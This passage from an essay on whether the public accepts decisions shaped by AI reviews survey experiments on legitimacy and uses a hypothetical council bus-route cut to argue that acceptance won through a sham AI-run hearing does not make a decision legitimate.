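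A review after the decision can consider the results, which earlier scrutiny can't, but it is also easy to hold one that changes nothing. Elliott reports for LBC that police chiefs heard a week after the ban that they should have let Maccabi's fans attend, but the ban stayed. The club had meanwhile announced that it would decline any tickets, so a reversal might have come too late to bring any of those fans to the match. Everything since then has concerned blame, apologies and rules for next time, which matter a good deal to Birmingham's Jews but could not change who was allowed in.

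In the bus case, the council can still use the same limit of ten stranded night workers for its review and, before the vote, name the month when someone outside the transport office will count them. It should also keep the prompts, the chatbot's answers and the original passenger counts until that review is over. The officer who spoke to the Dutch police turned his handwritten notes into an email eight days later and threw the notes away, and Cooke could not establish what the Dutch had told him.

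## Whether people accept decisions that AI has shaped

While someone outside the transport office counts the stranded workers, the council could also ask residents whether they accept the cut, which would measure perceived legitimacy. As Stone and Mittelstadt insist, a poll can't settle whether the council had the right to decide, but councillors still have good reasons to want the answers. The wording of the questions largely determines what those answers mean.

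### How researchers measure acceptance

In a typical survey, people read about a decision and rate their agreement with a series of statements. Lünich, Roth and Starke (2026), in *With AI through the energy crisis?*, asked 1,205 Germans about a plan for siting wind turbines, using a scale from 1 (do not agree at all) to 5 (fully agree).

| What the researchers wanted to measure | What people rated |
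|---|---|
| Input legitimacy | Whether people like them could influence the process |
| Throughput legitimacy | Whether the process was fair, satisfactory and appropriate |
| Output legitimacy: reaching the goal | Whether it would bring more turbines, a secure energy supply and a fair compromise with residents and nature conservation |
| Output legitimacy: the decision itself | Whether they accepted it, agreed with it and were satisfied with it |

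The last row averages three answers, but we need to see them separately to recognise losers' consent. A passenger who accepts the bus cut but thinks it wrong might answer 5, 1 and 1, while a motorist with vague doubts might answer 2, 2 and 3. Both average 2.3. Lünich and colleagues' respondents answered the three questions very consistently (Cronbach's alpha, which measures this consistency and has a maximum of 1, was 0.95). That is usually a good sign in a scale, but it may also mean that hardly any respondents accepted a decision they thought wrong.

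Most experiments use vignettes, short descriptions of invented cases. Researchers keep the story the same and vary one detail, such as who decides, so they can attribute differences in participants' ratings to that detail. The method is cheap and makes comparison easy, but the decisions don't affect the participants.

Ratings can also differ from behaviour. A motorist may tell a researcher that parking charges are legitimate and then park two streets away to avoid them. The passenger may call the cut illegitimate and still comply with it, because there is no bus to board. None of the experiments on AI described here measured whether people obeyed a decision. At most, as in the study by Fulay and colleagues, participants were asked how willing they would be to comply.

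### Tyler on fair treatment

Tom Tyler, an American psychologist, studied why people obey authorities who rule against them. For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), he interviewed Chicago residents about their dealings with the police and courts. He understood legitimacy as a felt obligation to obey, and found that it depended on whether people thought the authorities had treated them fairly, whether or not they got the result they wanted. If two drivers get the same fine but only one of the officers listens to the driver's side of the story, that driver is more likely, on Tyler's account, to accept the fine and think well of the police.

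This is encouraging for a council whose decision will disappoint some residents. However, later research on American courts, including work by Alex Badas, found that people who disagree with a ruling tend to see the court as less legitimate. Both findings can be true, because Tyler's drivers had met the officer, whereas most people learn about a court's ruling from the news and judge it partly by their politics. Residents who only read about the bus cut also learn of it secondhand, so a courteous hearing they did not attend may do little to change their minds.

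### Experiments before 2025

Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich ran the experiment on EU policy-making mentioned at the start. In April 2019, 572 members of a German online panel read about how the European Union divides its annual budget. Everyone saw the same spending chart, but the last paragraph varied. It said that politicians decided alone, that an AI system decided alone, or that the system suggested a budget and politicians passed it. The table shows how far the ratings on a five-point scale fell below those for politicians alone.

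| | AI suggests, politicians decide | AI decides alone |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens' influence | −0.26 | −0.49 |
| Fairness of the process | No significant difference | −0.35 |
| Reaching the goals | No significant difference | −0.22 |
| Approval of the decision | No significant difference | −0.35 |

People therefore objected to full automation on every measure, but to AI suggestions only because they seemed to leave citizens with less influence. Politicians deciding alone scored only 1.9 out of 5 for citizens' influence, so citizens had little to lose. The participants were volunteers, mostly university-educated. According to the text, the system would use all available data to produce optimal results, but the text didn't define an optimal budget. It left out the choice of goal, which a dissenter would probably most want to dispute.

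In *Governing algorithmic decisions*, Waldman and Martin studied public decisions in the United States, from which potholes to fix to which prisoners to parole. They recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each participant read 30 vignettes and moved a slider to show how far they agreed that "This decision is legitimate." The scale, hidden from participants, ran from −100 to +100. Of the participants, 305 rated decisions by humans and 294 rated decisions by a computer program.

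| Who decided | Average rating |
|---|---|
| A program, with a professional overseeing it | +9 |
| A program, with citizens notified | −4 |
| People | −9 |
| A program, with neither oversight nor notice | −26 |

Participants rated the program higher than human decision-makers once it had an overseer. But every vignette also stated how often the decisions were wrong, from 10 to 50 per cent of the time, and researchers varied this figure independently of the oversight. The overseer therefore raised the rating without making the decisions more accurate. Participants may have assumed that she would correct the mistakes later. Even so, the result suggests that a leader can gain acceptance for a process by naming an overseer who does not improve it.

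Mistakes also lowered ratings more for human decision-makers than for the program, by about 15 points versus 11 for each additional ten percentage points of error. This is hard to reconcile with research on algorithm aversion, the reluctance to use an algorithm after seeing it make a poor choice. The results may differ because rating a decision's legitimacy is a different task from choosing an adviser.

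In *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?*, Martin and Waldman (2022) ran nine surveys about companies, each with roughly 400 to 500 participants. The surveys described programs that picked advertisements or songs, removed videos, hired applicants and settled insurance claims. The effects varied between surveys, but some were consistently much larger than others.

| Change to the vignette | Effect on the rating |
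|---|---|
| The person affected gets a bad result instead of a good one | 13 to 44 points lower |
| The program uses race instead of online activity | 40 to 47 points lower |
| The program uses the day of the week instead of online activity | 23 to 35 points lower |
| The company offers an appeal instead of only a notice | 1 to 8 points higher |

Appeals could recover some of the legitimacy lost through a bad result, but most of that benefit disappeared when the program used race or the day of the week. Outcomes seem to matter far more here than in Tyler's work. But these surveys are a weak test of his theory, because it concerns how authorities treat people and participants only read that an appeal existed.

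### Wind turbines in Germany

The 2026 study of wind turbines tests something closer to an ordinary local decision. In the story people read, either a citizens' council or an AI system proposes possible sites, and a regional authority approves them. The AI system uses geographical data and information about how far local people accept turbines. These are the average ratings from people whose text did not describe energy as a matter of national security.

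| | Citizens' council | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens' influence | 2.98 | 2.76 |
| Fairness of the process | 3.08 | 3.09 |
| Reaching the goals | 3.40 | 3.42 |
| Approval of the decision | 3.33 | 3.30 |

Only the difference in citizens' influence was statistically significant. The pattern is the same as for AI suggestions about the EU budget, although the new sample matched the German population in age, sex and education. But Lünich and colleagues point out that the story with AI also replaces citizens' discussion of sites with data about citizens, so the lower score may reflect the missing discussion. German planners do not routinely use citizens' councils, and the gap might shrink if the comparison were with an ordinary planning office.

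The study included no version in which the AI system decided alone, so it can't show whether objections to full automation have weakened since 2019. Its data are also older than the publication date suggests, because the survey took place in July and August 2022, a few months before the release of ChatGPT.

The studies differ most on whether AI advice makes a human decision look better or worse. Waldman and Martin's participants preferred a supervised program to people, while participants in the two German experiments rated the hybrid slightly worse than human decision-makers on influence and otherwise no different. Lünich and colleagues also cite earlier research that ranked hybrids above human decision-makers for complex decisions, and other research that ranked them below. In *Applicants’ Fairness Perceptions of Algorithm-Driven Hiring Procedures*, people imagining themselves as job applicants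 found algorithm-driven selection less fair than selection by humans alone or by humans with an algorithm's help.

Part of the explanation is probably that "human-only" meant something different in each experiment: EU politicians in the first German one, a citizens' council in the second, and officials with a published error rate in the American one. People may prefer AI advice to a parole board that makes mistakes, but still prefer a meeting they could attend to AI advice. A council that wants to know how people will see its use of a chatbot should therefore compare that use with what it did before.

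### Advisers that share a person's reasons

The earlier sections assumed that dissenters care about reasons as well as results. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, tested something similar with AI advisers. They gave 121 people in the United States and Britain a questionnaire about their values, then showed them eight everyday dilemmas. In one, you can go to your friend Maya's birthday party or stay at home to prepare a presentation. For someone who values kindness above achievement, the three advisers would answer like this:

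| Adviser | Advice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the decision and the reasons | Go to the party | Being there shows Maya that you care |
| Matches only the decision | Go to the party | Turning up strengthens your reputation |
| Matches only the reasons | Stay at home | A friendship lasts if you don't overextend yourself |

When choosing which adviser to consult, participants picked the one that matched only their reasons in 40 per cent of choices, the one that matched both their reasons and their decision in 31 per cent, and the one that matched only their decision in 29 per cent. This seems encouraging for a council that closes a bus route but gives reasons the passenger cares about.

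However, the most direct test of reasons compares the two advisers that recommend going to the party, because only their reasons differ. Participants showed no significant preference between those two advisers (p = .54). They liked the combination of familiar values and an unexpected recommendation. Park and colleagues suggest that people wanted to consider an alternative. That makes sense when people are free to ignore the advice, but the passenger can't ignore the loss of her bus.

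Another difficulty is that the researchers worked out each "matching" decision from the questionnaire and did not treat it as a prediction of what the participant would do. A kind person with an important presentation might well prefer to stay at home, so some people who chose the third adviser may have done so because it recommended what they wanted.

Participants no longer clearly preferred any adviser when they considered using the same ones for new tasks, such as replying to a hostile comment or screening job candidates. They did not see how the advisers would handle these tasks. More people wanted no adviser at all, with the share rising from 12 per cent when they would only consult it to 27 per cent when it would draft a message for them to review and 38 per cent when it would act on their behalf. All the choices were hypothetical and none was political, but they suggest that people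 can want to hear someone's reasons without wanting to let them decide, which is roughly what Estlund would expect.

### What else affects people's answers

Acceptance falls as the stakes rise. Waldman and Martin's participants rated automated decisions about potholes +2 on average and those about parole −13. When a professional oversaw the program, the type of decision no longer made a significant difference to the ratings. The gap between low-stakes and high-stakes decisions was wider for companies' programs. In a survey that described only the type of decision, participants rated decisions about hiring and insurance 47 points lower than those about advertisements and music, though still slightly above zero.

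Whether people like the result can matter more than who produced it. In the German study, approval of the siting decision was 0.63 standard deviations higher among people whose attitude to wind power was one standard deviation more favourable, after allowing for other differences. Whether the sites came from the citizens' council or the AI system made a difference of about 0.02, which was not significant. Lünich and colleagues also cite a survey in which half the population accepted onshore wind farms in general, but only 35 per cent accepted one within 500 metres of home. A national average mostly reflects people who would not live that close to one.

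People who trusted politicians more gave higher ratings in both versions of the story. Trust in AI was also linked to higher ratings, and the link was stronger for the process and the decision when an AI system had proposed the sites. These are correlations, so they don't show that raising trust would raise acceptance. They also give little reason to expect that a distrusted council would gain credibility by using AI, since its residents may distrust both. In a wider review of surveys, *The public legitimacy of artificial intelligence governance*, Lünich and Starke (2026) find that views also vary with culture and knowledge.

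Half the German participants read a quotation from the economics minister, Robert Habeck, who called energy a weapon in an economic conflict. This appeal to urgency had no significant effect on any rating, with or without AI. The result doesn't rule out an effect of urgency, because Russia's war in Ukraine was already in the news and many participants who didn't read the quotation also saw energy as a security question.

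The effect of disclosing AI use is unclear. In Waldman and Martin's study, ratings were more than 20 points higher when an organisation notified citizens than when it neither notified them nor oversaw the program. But everyone in that part of the study read that a program had made the decision, so the low rating shows what people think of an organisation they know failed to disclose this, not what they would have thought if they had never found out. A council that conceals its chatbot might get higher ratings than one that discloses it, as long as nobody finds out, for example by requesting the records.

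People can also be persuaded by a message they know an AI system wrote. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) found that messages about public policy were just as persuasive with a label. The experiment measured changes of opinion, not legitimacy, but it means that a label at the bottom of the council's letter fulfils a duty of honesty without doing much to protect the reader from a bad argument.

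### A hearing that satisfies everyone

Imagine that the council has already signed the contract that ends route 14, but holds a hearing anyway. An AI interviewer talks to each passenger for as long as she likes. The next day she gets a letter, written by a chatbot, that quotes her, thanks her and explains the cut in terms of what she said she cared about. No councillor has read the interviews, and nothing in them could have changed the result. In a survey afterwards, every passenger gives both the process and the decision the highest rating.

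In *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (1990), Lind, Kanfer and Earley found that students thought a process was fairer if they could comment on a target for their work, even when the experimenter had already set the target. Tyler and his colleagues likewise found that letting people give their views is sometimes enough to make a process seem fair, even if their input doesn't affect the decision. In an experiment by Fulay and colleagues, people came to trust a process whose result the researchers had fixed in advance.

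Even complete acceptance wouldn't make this cut legitimate. The passenger who could prove that forty people use the evening bus told this to a program that had no one to pass it on to. She accepted the result because she believed that the council might have changed its mind. Her acceptance was real, but it depended on a false belief about how the decision was made.

Someone who thinks legitimacy depends on belief can reply that only informed acceptance counts, so the council should tell the passengers about the contract and ask them again. That is a sensible amendment, and most of them would presumably withdraw their full marks. Their reason would be that the council had decided before it listened, so the second survey would reveal a fault that was there even when everyone was happy.

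Some passengers might not mind learning the truth, because they liked the letters or never cared much about the bus. But they can't waive a complaint on behalf of the nurse from the next village, whom nobody interviewed; they can waive only their own.

The opposite can also happen. Suppose the council holds a real hearing, corrects its passenger count, has officials cost parking charges, and still closes the route by a narrow vote for reasons it publishes. Everyone goes home furious and gives the process the lowest marks. As with the happy passengers, how they feel about the hearing doesn't determine whether it was genuine.

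### When people go on refusing

Acceptance still seems to matter. Suppose a year later the residents know how the council decided, have read its reasons, and still reject the cut. Most people would feel something is wrong with the decision, even if they can't find a fault in the procedure.

Beetham's view explains part of this feeling. If power has to be justifiable in terms of the beliefs of the people subject to it, a council that has argued from those beliefs for a year and persuaded nobody should doubt whether it has a justification. Lasting rejection is also evidence against the decision, because passengers who have lived with the new timetable may know about problems that no consultation could have revealed, such as taxis that don't turn up at two in the morning. Some decisions also need cooperation to work. A parking charge raises no money for buses if nobody pays it, even if the council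 adopted it properly.

People can also persistently reject a decision because it is just. After the US Supreme Court ruled against racially segregated schools in 1954, many white Southerners resisted for years. Their resistance made the ruling harder to carry out, but it did not show that the ruling was flawed, because they were defending a system that denied Black children equal standing. So the council has to ask why people reject a decision. A passenger who objects that night workers can't get home gives a reason her neighbours can weigh, while a resident who objects that people from the next estate should not be able to reach the town centre does not give them such a reason.

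When the reasons are of the first kind, people who keep rejecting the decision have a claim to have it reopened. The council can keep its authority while it examines the objection, and the closure can stay in force, as a court's judgment does during an appeal. If people could cancel a decision by staying angry, the most stubborn group would win every dispute, and residents who had accepted their own losses in earlier years would have been foolish to do so.

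The council has to ask the people who lost out, more than once, to notice this kind of rejection. If 950 out of 1,000 residents accept the cut and the 50 who reject it include all forty evening bus passengers, the council could still truthfully announce that 95 per cent of residents accept its decision.
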